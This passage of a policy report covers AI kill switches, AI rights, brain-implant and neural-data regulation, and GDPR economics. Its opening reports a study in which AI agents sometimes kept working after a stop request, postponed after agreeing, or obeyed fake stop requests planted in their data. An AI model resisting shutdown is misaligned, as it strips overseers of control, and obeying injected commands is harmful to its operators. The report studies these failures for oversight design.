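Ordinary stop requests are easier to study on a large scale. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) took records of AI agents doing software work, inserted a request to stop at various points, and observed how seven current models responded. The models could check a digital signature to confirm the request was genuine. In 63,000 trials, they failed to comply 0.8% of the time on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on another, and 1.4% in conversations recorded from real developers' work. No model complied every time. The open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B refused or carried on in 0.9% of trials on the first set and 11.7% on the second, so a model that usually complies on one kind of work may not do so as reliably on another.

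The models gave different reasons for not stopping. Some doubted that the request was genuine, and others said that the task came first or was nearly finished. One model treated a budget warning with an instruction to stop at once as a reason to hurry. In the developers' conversations, about 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed the signature, so doubt about the sender can't easily explain them. But in nearly a fifth of the failures in those conversations, the model agreed to stop and then chose the response for postponing. A model's stated reason may also not be its real one.

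Failures generally rose when the researchers removed the signature check. On the second set of tasks, the failure rate of Anthropic's Fable 5 rose from 0% to 23%. In another test without the signature check, the researchers hid fake stop requests in the data that agents were reading. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of the 32 fakes, and Fable 5 obeyed one. An agent that stops for anybody is easy to sabotage, so it needs a way to recognise a genuine order as much as the company's engineers do.

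These tests are limited because they measure whether a model complies with a request, not whether it would try to stop people from making one. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Biyani and colleagues had two other models judge how much each transcript looked like a test, and those models rated the developers' conversations the least test-like.

Developers' own reports are broadly reassuring. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, rates Fable 5 as posing "very low alignment risk" and reports no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June, gives Sonnet 5 the same rating but puts its risk higher than that of earlier Sonnet models. In both reports Anthropic is judging its own products, and the judgements cover far more than shutdown. A regulator would still need figures on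 how often each model fails to stop, and in what kind of work.

### Switches that need no cooperation

A low failure rate can still matter when there are many agents. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to comply in 0.3% of trials on the second set of tasks. The OpenAI test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion involved 1,200 agents, and a 0.3% failure rate would leave three or four of them running. A switch required by law should therefore work even if the model does not comply, by revoking the agent's passwords, stopping its program or cutting off the servers.

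An agent's cooperation is still useful because, unlike an agent that suddenly loses its server, one that obeys can finish copying a record and report what it has left undone. A sensible procedure would ask the agent to stop, allow it a short time to do so, and then cut it off whatever it replies. If the agent is already breaking into a hospital's network, the operator should skip the request and cut it off immediately.

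A duty like the one in the AI Kill Switch Act, to maintain the ability to stop a system, means little without realistic tests. A company could send a stop command to one idle agent, watch it stop, and be satisfied. A better test would stop several thousand busy agents at once, count how many were still running a minute later, and check whether any started again. Testers should also repeat the test assuming that the model will not help. Perez would extend the duty to every place where somebody can halt an agent, and would give independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence. He expects some stops to fail anyway, so he also wants fallbacks that do not rely on AI. A hospital, for example, might keep a way to schedule operations by hand.

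### Rights for AI systems

Some people think the law may one day have to consider an AI system's own interests. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, argue that the law could still require an off-switch. Their argument concerns possible future systems that are sentient and able to govern themselves. They do not think current language models qualify, and they do not advocate building systems that would.

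Alexander and Simon's argument depends on the difference between suspending an AI system and deleting it. If operators save a system's weights and current state, they can restart it later, so on many theories of identity it has not died. American law already lets the state restrict people's liberty to protect others, through quarantine, detention before trial and involuntary commitment to hospital. Alexander and Simon think courts could treat suspension the same way, with regular reviews of whether it is still necessary. Permanent deletion would be much harder to justify.

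The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark, the historian Yuval Harari and the technology executive Mustafa Suleyman oppose such rights because they fear these would make it harder to justify switching off a dangerous system. That fear seems reasonable even if Alexander and Simon are right about the law. An official who expects a lawsuit on behalf of the machine may hesitate for an hour, which could be too long. A statute could reduce the problem by letting the suspension take effect before the hearing, as California's plan would do for companies.

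Indefinite suspension is harder to fit into this scheme. If reviewers never find the system safe to restart, storing it for fifty years may be little different from deleting it, and somebody has to pay for the storage and protect the weights from theft. Alexander and Simon also suggest that advanced systems might cooperate more readily with people who recognised their rights. They may be right, but the off-switch would still have to work on a system that refused to cooperate.

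## Rules for brain implants and other devices joined to the body

A brain-computer interface links the brain to a machine by recording brain activity, stimulating the brain, or both. Shutting down an implant changes what the wearer's own body can do, while shutting down an AI model takes a tool away from its users, so it matters a great deal who can decide to shut down an implant. Most of the new laws deal with the data these devices collect, not with who can shut them down.

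### What the devices do, and for how many people

The best-known implant comes from Neuralink, which Elon Musk co-founded. A surgical robot inserts fine electrodes into the part of the brain that controls the hands and arms. When a paralysed person tries to move a hand, the implant detects the signals and software turns them into cursor movements. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*, which compiles the company's announcements, reports 21 participants at the end of January 2026, with trials in the United States, Canada, Britain and the United Arab Emirates. In July 2026 Neuralink released a video of a participant driving an electric wheelchair by thought, according to 钛媒体's *420亿估值背后* (2026). By late October no regulator had approved the implant for sale.

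Neuralink reports that some participants have typed up to 40 words a minute and that a medical student uses his implant for up to 17 hours a day. The company also reports no serious harm caused by the device, though 21 people are too few to rule out uncommon complications.

Very few people have such implants so far. A 2024 review by Michelle Patrick-Krueger and colleagues counted 67 participants in trials of implanted interfaces up to the end of 2023. Neuralink's 21 bring that to 88, and other companies have run trials since, so the total is probably somewhat over a hundred.

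These implants mostly record brain activity. Far more people, well over 100,000, have had deep brain stimulation, in which electrodes send pulses into the brain to treat Parkinson's disease and some other conditions. Older stimulators send pulses at a fixed setting that a doctor chooses. "Closed-loop" devices also record brain activity and adjust the stimulation in response. One made by NeuroPace, on sale in the United States since 2013, monitors the brain for the start of an epileptic seizure and sends a pulse to interrupt it. American regulators approved a self-adjusting stimulator for Parkinson's disease in 2025. A closed-loop device may act on the brain hundreds of times a day, usually without the wearer feeling anything.

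Healthy people can also buy headsets that record brain activity through the scalp. CBS News' *What's the age of your brain?* found dozens of consumer devices for sale online, including headphones that estimate the age of the wearer's brain.

### Privacy, influence and dependence

A device can do what its wearer commands and still threaten their autonomy, because other people may be able to read the neural data it records (information obtained by measuring a person's nervous system). Suppose a haulage company gives its drivers headbands that detect drowsiness. The readings could prevent crashes, but a manager could also use them to find out who is losing interest in the job, and even drivers who know this can't easily hide their loss of interest.

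Today's headsets are much too crude to read thoughts. Cornejo-Plaza, Cippitani and Pasquino (2024), in *Chilean Supreme Court ruling on the protection of brain activity*, cite research in which brain data revealed people's age, sex and sexual orientation, but they regard mind-reading as closer to science fiction. They worry more that a company may keep a recording for years and that later software will extract more information from it.

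A stimulating device can also alter the wearer's mood or choices. In 2004 Dutch doctors described a 62-year-old man whose stimulator relieved his severe Parkinson's disease but made him manic, and he ran up large debts. With the stimulator off, he was lucid but bedridden. The doctors asked him in that state what he wanted, and he chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital. Neither setting clearly restored his autonomy. An implant that only records can't alter mood or choices directly, but software attached to it might. For example, if a speech implant finishes its user's sentences, he may find correcting them tiring and accept words he would not have chosen.

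Dependence on the manufacturer is a more ordinary problem that has already done serious harm, and privacy laws don't address it. Wearers need the company for software, spare parts and technical advice, and may lose an ability if it runs out of money.

### Musk's case for joining people to machines

Musk sees these devices as a way to protect people from AI. *The Merge*, by the journalist Vance, reports Musk's belief that humans and machines will become one, and LatestLY's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Reaches 21 Global Trial Participants* describes bridging human and artificial intelligence as part of Neuralink's long-term plan. Musk has argued since about 2016 that people already use their phones as a kind of extra brain but communicate with them very slowly, through their thumbs. An AI system that thinks millions of times faster would find people as slow as people find plants, and might at best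 treat them as pets. A faster connection would let people keep up and keep making the decisions. If it worked, it would help with the gradual loss of control, which kill switches do little to prevent.

The main reply is that the brain is the slow part. "The Unbearable Slowness of Being", a paper by Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology, estimates that people think and act at about 10 bits per second, whether they are typing, playing a video game or solving a Rubik's cube. (One bit is a choice between two equally likely options.) An implant can't send a person's intentions faster than the person forms them. Neuralink's results fit this estimate. Tesla Mag reports that an able-bodied person using a mouse transmits 8 to 10 bits per second, and that several Neuralink participants have reached that range and one has exceeded 10. This is a wonderful result for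 someone who can't move, but an able-bodied person would gain almost nothing from it.

The estimate depends on what counts as useful information, and a future implant might help in other ways, such as by supplying memories or facts. But a connection that puts information into the brain gives whoever runs the software a way to influence the user. A person who needed the connection to keep a job would also find it hard to turn it off. So joining people to machines could speed up the loss of autonomy that Musk wants to prevent.

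### Chile's amendment and the Emotiv case

In October 2021 Chile became the first country to mention brain activity in its constitution. The amendment requires science and technology to serve people and respect their physical and mental integrity. It also requires legislators to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it, but it names no regulator and sets no penalty.

Guido Girardi, a former senator who had co-sponsored the amendment, brought the first case under it. He had bought an Insight headset from Emotiv, a San Francisco company. Under his free licence, Emotiv stored his recordings in its cloud but didn't let him export them. He complained that Emotiv kept brain data for research even after users closed their accounts. Emotiv answered that he had agreed to its terms and never asked it to delete anything, and that its research data were anonymous. An appeal court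 rejected his claim in May 2023.

In August the Supreme Court reversed that decision. It held that accepting a product's terms is not consent to take part in scientific research, which requires specific consent to a stated purpose (Corte Suprema de Chile, 2023). It ordered Emotiv to delete Girardi's data and told the health and customs authorities to examine the device. But the deletion order covered only Girardi, and the court declined to make Emotiv change its privacy policies (Taipei Times, 2023).

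The examination achieved little. The court wanted the authorities to analyse such devices before anyone sold them, although the public health institute had already told it that Insight needed no authorisation. Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* reports that in 2024 the institute concluded that Insight was not a medical device, because Emotiv did not sell it for diagnosis or treatment. This put the headset outside the institute's ordinary powers and left no clear regulator for the mood or attention scores that a headset's software works out from the signals.

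A bill to fill such gaps passed the Senate years ago and is now in the Chamber of Deputies, where a committee was still hearing experts in April 2026. *Chile's 2021 constitutional neurorights amendment* argues that until the bill passes, the amendment works more as guidance than as a working system of regulation. Someone with a complaint can sue, as Girardi did, but he is a former senator, and few people who buy a headset know the law as well as he does.

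### Neural-data laws in the United States

American states have mostly added neural data to existing privacy laws. Mondaq's *You Read My Mind* counts ten states that have drafted such laws and four that have passed them. The laws define neural data differently enough to change the legal outcome.

Colorado's law, in force since August 2024, was the first. It classes neural data as "sensitive", so a company generally needs a person's consent to process it. But the law covers biological data only if somebody uses it, or intends to use it, to identify people. A company that records brainwaves to score concentration, and identifies its customers by password, could argue that the law doesn't apply.

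California's law, in force since January 2025, has no such condition. It relies on customers to tell a business to limit how it uses their neural data and to stop selling it. Mondaq's *California’s 2026 Legislative Session Wraps* (2026) describes a bill, AB 1542, that would have replaced this opt-out with a ban on selling sensitive data. Governor Newsom rejected a ban of this kind in September as "a step too far", according to Grande's *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales* (2026). His objection has some merit, since a customer might willingly share recordings in return for a cheaper headset. But very few people read a privacy notice closely enough to find the opt-out.

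Connecticut protects data from the brain and spinal cord but not from the nerves in the rest of the body. Data from a wristband that controls a computer by picking up signals in the wearer's arm might therefore be protected in California but not in Connecticut. Montana added neural data to its law on genetic privacy. Mondaq's *Neural Data Is The Next Frontier In Biometric Privacy* describes a pending Illinois bill that would extend the state's biometric privacy act to neural data. The bill would be a bigger threat to companies than most of the other laws, because individuals can sue under the Illinois act without waiting for a regulator.

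California has gone further for employees. *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (Johnson, 2026) describes how companies, lawmakers and unions there competed to shape the rules. The resulting law, AB 1883, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It forbids employers to use AI surveillance tools to collect neural data or infer employees' emotions, according to Hunton's *California Enacts New Restrictions on AI-Based Employee Monitoring* (2026). A ban makes more sense at work than in a shop, since an employee who refuses a headband may lose her job. But the law exempts tools that ensure safety, so the haulage company could probably keep its drowsiness headbands, and Hunton mentions no separate limit on what else the company might do with the readings. The maximum penalty is $500 per violation. If each of 200 drivers counted as one violation, the company could owe up to $100,000.

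The only federal measure is a proposal, the Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act, or MIND Act, which three Democratic senators announced in September 2025. It would direct the Federal Trade Commission to study how companies collect and use neural data and to recommend rules. It would not itself require companies to get consent or delete data. Sean Pauzauskie, a Colorado neurologist who led the campaign for the state's law, helped draft it. Like other pending bills, it lapses in January 2027 if Congress hasn't passed it.

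None of these laws addresses what a stimulating device does to the person wearing it, or what happens when its maker closes.

### UNESCO's recommendation

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. UN News' *Mind over machine* (2025) describes it as non-binding guidance that countries can base their own policies on. A company that makes neurotechnology headsets has to comply only where a government has turned the recommendation into law.

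The recommendation addresses influence much more directly than the American laws. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* reports that it asks governments to prohibit manipulative uses of neural data in recommender systems, restrict its use for "nudging", and forbid marketing to people through neurotechnology while they sleep. It also asks them to forbid anyone from pressuring people to enhance themselves. That would protect an office worker whose employer promoted only staff with implants, which Musk's plans make at least imaginable. CADE's *UNESCO adopts first global ethical framework for neurotechnology* adds that the recommendation warns against products that foster dependency.

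According to a UNESCO brochure, the organization's principles also cover non-neural data from which someone could infer a mental state, presumably including eye movements and heart rate. California's definition excludes anything inferred from non-neural information. The difference matters because a camera that follows a shopper's gaze may reveal more about what she wants than a cheap neural headset does.

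The obvious weakness is enforcement, and the United States, where Neuralink and Emotiv are based, is due to leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026.

### What medical approval checks

The strictest rules apply to implants because they are medical devices. In the United States, a company needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to test an experimental brain implant in people. To sell it, the company normally has to provide reasonable assurance that the implant is safe and effective. The FDA can also restrict how doctors use the device, require further studies or order a recall.

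A company can use an easier route, called a humanitarian device exemption, for devices that treat rare conditions. It must show that the device is reasonably safe and that its probable benefits outweigh its risks, but it doesn't have to prove effectiveness to the usual standard. Without the exemption, these patients might have no device at all, because large trials are impractical for rare conditions and sales may never cover the cost of running them.

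Whichever route a company takes, approval depends on the device's intended use, so a "wellness" headset usually doesn't need it. Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues point out that the EU's medical-device regulation also covers some products without a medical purpose. These include equipment that stimulates the brain through the skull, but not headsets that only record brain activity. This distinction is sensible for physical safety, but it leaves privacy to other laws.

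FDA approval also doesn't guarantee that the company will still exist in five years. The agency can take an unsafe product off the market, but approval doesn't oblige the maker to keep repairing its product.

### Two companies that stopped

The Seattle company NeuroVista developed an implant that warned people with epilepsy when a seizure was likely. Electrodes on the surface of the brain sent signals to a handheld unit, which showed a red light when the risk was high. Fifteen people received it in an Australian trial that began in 2010. One of them, Rita Leggett, had lived with severe epilepsy since early childhood. The warnings gave her time to take medication, and she began doing things she had not dared to do. She told researchers that she and the device had become one.

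Then NeuroVista ran out of money, and participants were told to have their implants taken out. Leggett resisted for as long as she could and was the last participant to give up the device. She and her husband tried to buy it and were ready to remortgage their house. She later described the loss as losing part of herself. Frederic Gilbert, Marcello Ienca and Mark Cook discussed her case in 2023 and argued that removing such a device against a person's wishes may violate human rights.

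There were medical reasons to remove the implant. The trial had recorded four serious adverse events within a year of implantation, including an infection, and an implant that nobody maintains may become more dangerous with time. The device's predictions were also good enough to switch on the warnings in only ten of the fifteen patients. But she knew these risks and wanted to accept them. Surgeons generally can't operate on a competent adult without consent, so she presumably agreed, though it was hardly a free choice because nobody would support the device if she refused.

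People with the Argus II implant kept their devices but lost the support of its maker, the Californian company Second Sight. The implant gave some blind people a crude form of vision. A camera in a pair of glasses sent images to a small computer, which passed them to 60 electrodes on the retina. The FDA allowed the sale of the Argus II in 2013 under a humanitarian exemption, and more than 350 people worldwide received one. Second Sight stopped making it in 2019 and laid off most of its staff the next year, as Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris reported in the magazine IEEE Spectrum in 2022.

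Patients could still see with the Argus II until a part broke. One of them, Ross Doerr, needed a scan because his doctors suspected a brain tumour. A magnetic resonance scan can be dangerous for someone with an implant, and he could not get the information he needed from the company, so he had a different kind of scan. The implants became less useful, and Doerr's became an obstacle to other medical care, even though nobody had ordered them to be switched off.

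"Shutting down" an implant can therefore mean several things, and each affects the wearer differently.

| What stops | Effect on the wearer | Who can usually do it |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data to the company | None, if the device can work without the company's servers | The company, sometimes the wearer |
| Stimulation | Symptoms return, sometimes dangerously | The wearer or a doctor |
| Updates, parts and advice | The device works until something fails | The company |
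| The whole device, through surgery | Loss of the ability it gave, and the risks of an operation | A surgeon, with the wearer's consent |

### Continued care, off-switches and removal

The most useful reform would be to arrange support before implantation. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for research on people, already asks researchers and sponsors to plan in advance how participants can keep a treatment that helps them. But it is only an ethical code, and a bankrupt company is unlikely to be able to keep its promises. Ethicists and patients' advocates have therefore proposed insurance, money held in trust, and common technical standards that would let another company take over the support.

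The financial burden would depend heavily on the company's size. If support costs $10,000 a year per person and a regulator requires companies to set aside ten years' worth in advance, Neuralink would need $2.1 million for 21 participants, about 0.3% of the $650 million it announced raising in June 2025. A start-up with $15 million and 50 volunteers would need $5 million, a third of its money. A shared insurance fund would be fairer to small companies, because only some of them fail.

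Companies could also deposit their designs and software with a third party, which would release them if support ended. When the maker of his cluster headache implant collapsed, Markus Möllmann-Bohle, a German electrical engineer, kept the implant working by repairing the equipment himself. Most patients can't, but a hospital with the right documents might do it for them.

Wearers should also have a way to stop the device, and some already do. A person with NeuroPace's implant can suspend stimulation by holding a magnet over it. Many people with deep brain stimulators have a handheld control. A legal right to such a switch should cover data and function separately, so that a person who controls a wheelchair through an implant could stop it from sending recordings to the company and still use the wheelchair.

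A simple off button wouldn't suit everybody. Someone who is completely paralysed could use the implant itself to switch it off but not to switch it back on, so a carer would need to be able to restart it. For some people with advanced Parkinson's disease, suddenly losing stimulation can be life-threatening. The Dutch patient's stimulator influenced the judgement he would have used to decide whether to switch it off, so his doctors asked him while it was off. A patient could also write down, before the first operation, when a doctor may override the switch.

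The manufacturer may need to act without waiting for the wearer, for example if criminals find a way to control the stimulation remotely. A good rule would allow this only to prevent serious physical harm, and would require the company to tell the wearer and a doctor at once. The device should switch to a steady setting that a doctor has already approved rather than turn off.

Consent to removal needs its own procedure. A volunteer who agrees to an implant in 2027 can't know how much she will depend on it in 2030, so signing the first form should not count as agreeing to have it taken out. Before a trial starts, the researchers should explain who will own the device and what will happen if the money runs out. When the trial ends, she should be able to keep the device if a doctor thinks the risk is tolerable. She would also need continued care for that right to be of any use, as Leggett's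 case shows.

### Whether people need new rights

Since 2017 several scholars have argued that human rights law needs new "neurorights". Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed one set, and the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste and his colleagues, who later advised Chile's Senate, proposed another. Yuste's list has five: mental privacy, personal identity, free will, fair access to mental enhancement, and protection from biased algorithms. Chile's amendment began with these five, but the final text names none of them.

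Belisario, Villavicencio Miranda and Zúñiga Fajuri (2026), in *Neuroderechos en Chile*, consider even the shorter text redundant. Chile's constitution already protected privacy and mental integrity, and its data law already let people have their data deleted. They argue that a new threat to a right doesn't create a new right, just as a new weapon doesn't change the right to life. They think the court should have decided the Emotiv case under the data law. They also regard the lawsuit as political theatre, since Girardi knew what he was buying.

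Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues reply that data law protects information only if somebody can connect it to a person. Emotiv used this argument when it described its research data as anonymous. A recording that is anonymous today may become identifiable when better software arrives, and by then the company may have sold it. Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues also note that Chile's data law doesn't list neural data as sensitive, though they accept that judges could have interpreted it that way. Yuste told Spichak that some of the criticism is "poorly informed" (*The Controversial Push for New Brain and Neurorights*, 2025).

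The critics are probably right that the old law could have produced the same deletion order, but the appeal court had that law available and still rejected Girardi's claim. The amendment seems to have made the Supreme Court take the matter more seriously, which is a real but modest benefit. A clear definition of neural data in an ordinary privacy law would probably have achieved as much with less risk.

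Both sides have more trouble with the other harms. Leggett already had a right to refuse surgery, but she still lost her device. A right to mental integrity might have given her a stronger argument in court, but the company had no money. Second Sight's patients needed spare parts and someone to answer their calls. An insurance requirement would have helped Leggett and these patients more than any of the five neurorights.

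The case for a new right looks strongest for stimulation. Privacy law barely addresses a device that makes its wearer more trusting while an advertisement plays. The law of bodily integrity may not help either if the wearer agreed to the implant and nobody touched her again. Legislators could forbid the use itself, as UNESCO recommends. The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from* (2026) argues similarly for data that laws based on use would protect basic researchers without halting science. California's employment law partly works this way, since it bans employers from inferring emotions, whether with a headband or a camera.

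### Costs to developers and patients

There is hardly any evidence on what neural-data laws cost. Investment in neurotechnology rose by about 700% between 2014 and 2021, according to Smedley (2025), but that was before most of these laws existed. Neuralink raised its $650 million after Colorado and California had acted, which suggests that the laws didn't deter its investors. That is weak evidence about small headset companies, which depend more on data and have less money for lawyers.

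In Chile, almost ten months passed between the Supreme Court's ruling and the health institute's formal resolution, in May 2024, that the Insight headset isn't a medical device. That is a long delay for a company waiting to sell it.

The bill pending in Chile could do more harm. Belisario and colleagues, drawing on earlier critics, warn that it would forbid using brain-computer interfaces on patients who can't consent. Some of those patients can't consent because they can't communicate, and an interface might let them. The bill also defines neurotechnology so broadly that it might cover deep brain stimulation and brain monitoring during surgery. Nobody has measured how many patients would lose treatment. Amendments could remove the consent problem by letting a relative or a court consent, with a duty to ask the patient as soon as they can communicate.

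The best-documented delay for implants comes from medical approval. In early 2022, according to Reuters, the FDA rejected Neuralink's first application for a human trial over concerns about the battery, possible movement of the electrode threads, and whether surgeons could remove the device without damaging the brain. The FDA gave permission in May 2023, so people with paralysis waited about a year longer for a trial.

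The FDA had reason to worry about the threads. Within weeks of the first operation, in January 2024, some of them had pulled out of Noland Arbaugh's brain tissue, and he temporarily lost some control of the cursor. Neuralink restored his control by changing the software and then altered its procedure. Tesla Mag reports that the signal improved in 18 of the next 20 participants. The year's delay didn't prevent the fault, but starting the trial with one patient limited the number of people it affected.

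## What past regulation has done to innovation and competition

Laws on neural data are too new to show what they cost developers. Europe's general privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since 25 May 2018, and economists have studied it closely. It offers a good test of the objection that technology rules slow innovation and distort markets. The objection combines several claims, any of which could be true without the others:

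- Rules impose fixed costs, which weigh most on small firms.
- They delay products.
- They discourage new products and companies from entering a market.
- They help large firms at the expense of smaller rivals.
- They push investment and business abroad.

The claim about fixed costs is mostly arithmetic. If every company must spend €200,000 on lawyers and record-keeping, the expense is 10% of revenue for a company with €2 million in sales and 0.01% for one with €2 billion. The other claims depend on how people react to the rules.

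The GDPR requires organisations to have a legal ground, such as consent, for handling personal data. It also lets people see, correct and delete what an organisation holds about them. The maximum fine is 4% of worldwide annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger.

### Apps that closed and apps that never opened

The most dramatic results come from phone apps. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About 100,000 apps had been disappearing each quarter, but around 600,000 did in the quarter when the GDPR took effect. Over the surrounding year, the store lost about 1.1 million more apps than usual. The apps that left accounted for only about 3% of usage.

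The fall in new apps probably matters more. The number of new apps fell by 47% after the GDPR, and the number that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, so some of the missing apps would have been popular. If developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, a rule that halves the number of launches also removes nearly half of the successes. Using an economic model, Janßen and colleagues estimate that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the value they get from apps, not counting any value they place on privacy.

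It is unclear whether the GDPR caused the apps to disappear. Janßen and colleagues admit that they have no proper comparison group, because the law applies to any company that handles Europeans' data. About 42% of apps by EU developers disappeared in the year after the law took effect, but so did 38% to 50% of apps by developers in six countries outside the EU, including India and Japan. Either the GDPR affected developers outside the EU too, or something else was removing apps.

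Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, argue that the study by Janßen and colleagues probably overestimates the law's effect on exits because it doesn't account for Google clearing outdated and low-quality apps out of its store at about that time. The number of apps in Apple's store hardly changed in the quarter when the law took effect. Janßen and colleagues had ruled out Google's policy changes because these came too early or too late to explain the spike in exits, but Kollnig and Binns say the study overlooked the clean-up. In support of its view, the study also found that apps asking for sensitive information were about twice as likely to leave within a quarter as apps that asked for none.

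The number of new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store, which Google's clean-up can't explain, so the evidence that the law reduced entry is stronger than the evidence that it caused exits. But entry began to fall before the law took effect and was still falling in 2020. Developers may have been anticipating the law, as Janßen and colleagues think, or the market may have been filling up.

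A 2019 survey of 650 German app developers provides some direct evidence. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. These effects are real but much smaller than the headline figures suggest.

### How Google and Facebook gained

Most websites rely on outside companies, or vendors, to sell advertising space, count visitors or show videos. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, recorded which vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used during 2018. They visited each site repeatedly through a connection that appeared to be in France. One week after the GDPR took effect, the sites had cut their links to vendors by 15%.

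Websites were more likely to keep big vendors than small ones. Concentration, which rises as a few companies take a larger share of the links between websites and vendors, increased by 17%, mostly because Google and Facebook gained relative to other vendors. It rose whether or not a site asked visitors for consent, so the websites' own choices seem to have caused the increase. A site owner worried about fines may have felt safer with a well-known vendor that had a large legal department.

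By the end of 2018 both effects had disappeared overall. Among advertising vendors, where regulators were paying most attention, sites still had 6% fewer links than before and concentration was still 6% higher. The recovery may reflect weak enforcement, since regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020. Vendor use had also been growing for years, and there is no clean comparison group to show how much it would have grown without the law.

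The results from Johnson and colleagues support the claim that rules can favour large firms, at least for a while and in the part of the market where enforcement looks most likely. The study measured links rather than prices, so it doesn't show that websites paid more for services.

### Where the venture capital went

Start-ups usually lose money for years and depend on investors, so a fall in investment could mean fewer new companies later. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment*, compared venture deals in Europe, the United States and other countries between 2014 and 2019. After the GDPR took effect, European technology companies received 26% fewer deals a month relative to American ones. First funding rounds fell by 18%.

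A relative fall of this kind can occur even if European investment grew. If monthly deals had risen from 100 to 110 in Europe and from 100 to 149 in the United States, Europe would have about 26% fewer deals than if it had matched American growth. An American boom seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because Jia and colleagues found a similarly large fall when they compared Europe with the rest of the world. For companies that depend heavily on data, the fall was about 31%, according to the publisher's summary of the research, INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021).

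Later studies examined which investors withdrew. In *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that European deals led by American investors fell by 21%. Deals by European investors fell by 13%, but this was not statistically significant, so it could be due to chance. In a revised version of the paper, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) also compared European industries that rely heavily on data with those that don't. Funding rounds with American investors and no European ones fell by 19% in the data-heavy industries relative to the others. This is a stricter test, because an event that affected all European start-ups equally would not produce that difference.

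Foreign investors did pull back, which partly supports the claim that rules push investment abroad. None of these studies shows that start-ups themselves moved, though the researchers think some may in the long run. Jia and colleagues also warn against applying their results to other laws. They do see a wider problem, because each country can attract investors by keeping its rules lax, even if everyone would be better off with strict rules everywhere.

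### What users got in return

The GDPR was meant to protect people's data, and it partly did. The share of new apps that asked for at least one sensitive permission, such as access to the user's location or contacts, fell from about 50% before the law to about 44% after it. Among the most-used new apps, it fell from 57% to 47%. But apps had already been getting less intrusive. Once Janßen and colleagues allowed for that trend, the overall fall they could link to the GDPR shrank from 6.5 percentage points to 2.3.

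Fewer companies also tracked website visitors, but the drop mostly lasted only a few months. Many sites got around the consent rules by showing a large "OK" button and hiding the alternatives behind another menu, and some placed tracking files before the visitor had answered.

The legal rights have lasted longer. Anyone in the EU can ask a company for a copy of their data or tell it to delete the data. In Chile, the buyer of a brain-reading headset had to go to the Supreme Court to get their data deleted. The value of these rights is hard to measure, because most people never use them, but someone hiding from a violent former partner may value them more than any number of new apps. The studies therefore measure the costs of the GDPR much better than its benefits, and comparing only what is easy to measure will make almost any privacy law look bad.

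### Staying at 49 employees

In France, a company that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council with its own budget, create a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative, among other duties. Unusually many French companies stay just below that size. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, asked whether the threshold also makes companies less inventive. They matched patents to about 182,000 firms between 1994 and 2007, all of which had 10 to 100 employees when they first appeared in the data.

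Larger firms are generally more likely to hold a patent, but the share with a patent drops sharply just below 50 employees. To check whether the rules were responsible, Aghion and colleagues studied how firms responded when foreign demand for their exports suddenly rose. Most firms patented more, but those with 45 to 49 employees responded much less, perhaps because they did not want the growth that a new product would bring.

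Aghion and colleagues estimate that crossing the threshold costs a firm as much as a 2.6% tax on its profits. For a hypothetical company with 49 employees and €1 million in annual profit, hiring a 50th employee would therefore cost the equivalent of €26,000 a year in tax.

| Choice | Profit before the cost of the rules | Profit after it |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at 49 employees | €1,000,000 | €1,000,000 |
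| Make a small improvement and hire three people | €1,020,000 | €993,480 |
| Develop a major new product and hire thirty | €1,300,000 | €1,266,200 |

The cost of the rules, which apply to the whole company and not just to the three new employees, makes the small improvement unprofitable, but the major product is still worth launching. This fits another finding of the study, that the threshold discouraged only minor inventions. Firms that did innovate also turned more towards labour-saving machines.

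Aghion and colleagues calculate that the rules reduce innovation across the whole economy by 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. This estimate comes from an economic model and is less certain than the drop just below 50 employees, which is visible in the data. It also leaves out what workers gain. In an article for general readers, Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that the rules could still be worthwhile if society values job security very highly.

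### Thresholds in AI bills

AI bills use thresholds to spare small companies, but these thresholds could also discourage growth. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a covered system. A company that earns $490 million and keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit would need $25 million in extra revenue to cover compliance costs of $5 million a year. It would therefore be worse off with revenue between $500 million and $515 million than at $490 million.

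That is a narrow range, and successful AI companies have been growing so fast that they would pass through it quickly. A French engineering firm that hires two people a year can stay at 49 employees for a very long time, but a company whose revenue goes from $300 million to $900 million in a year never stays just below the threshold.

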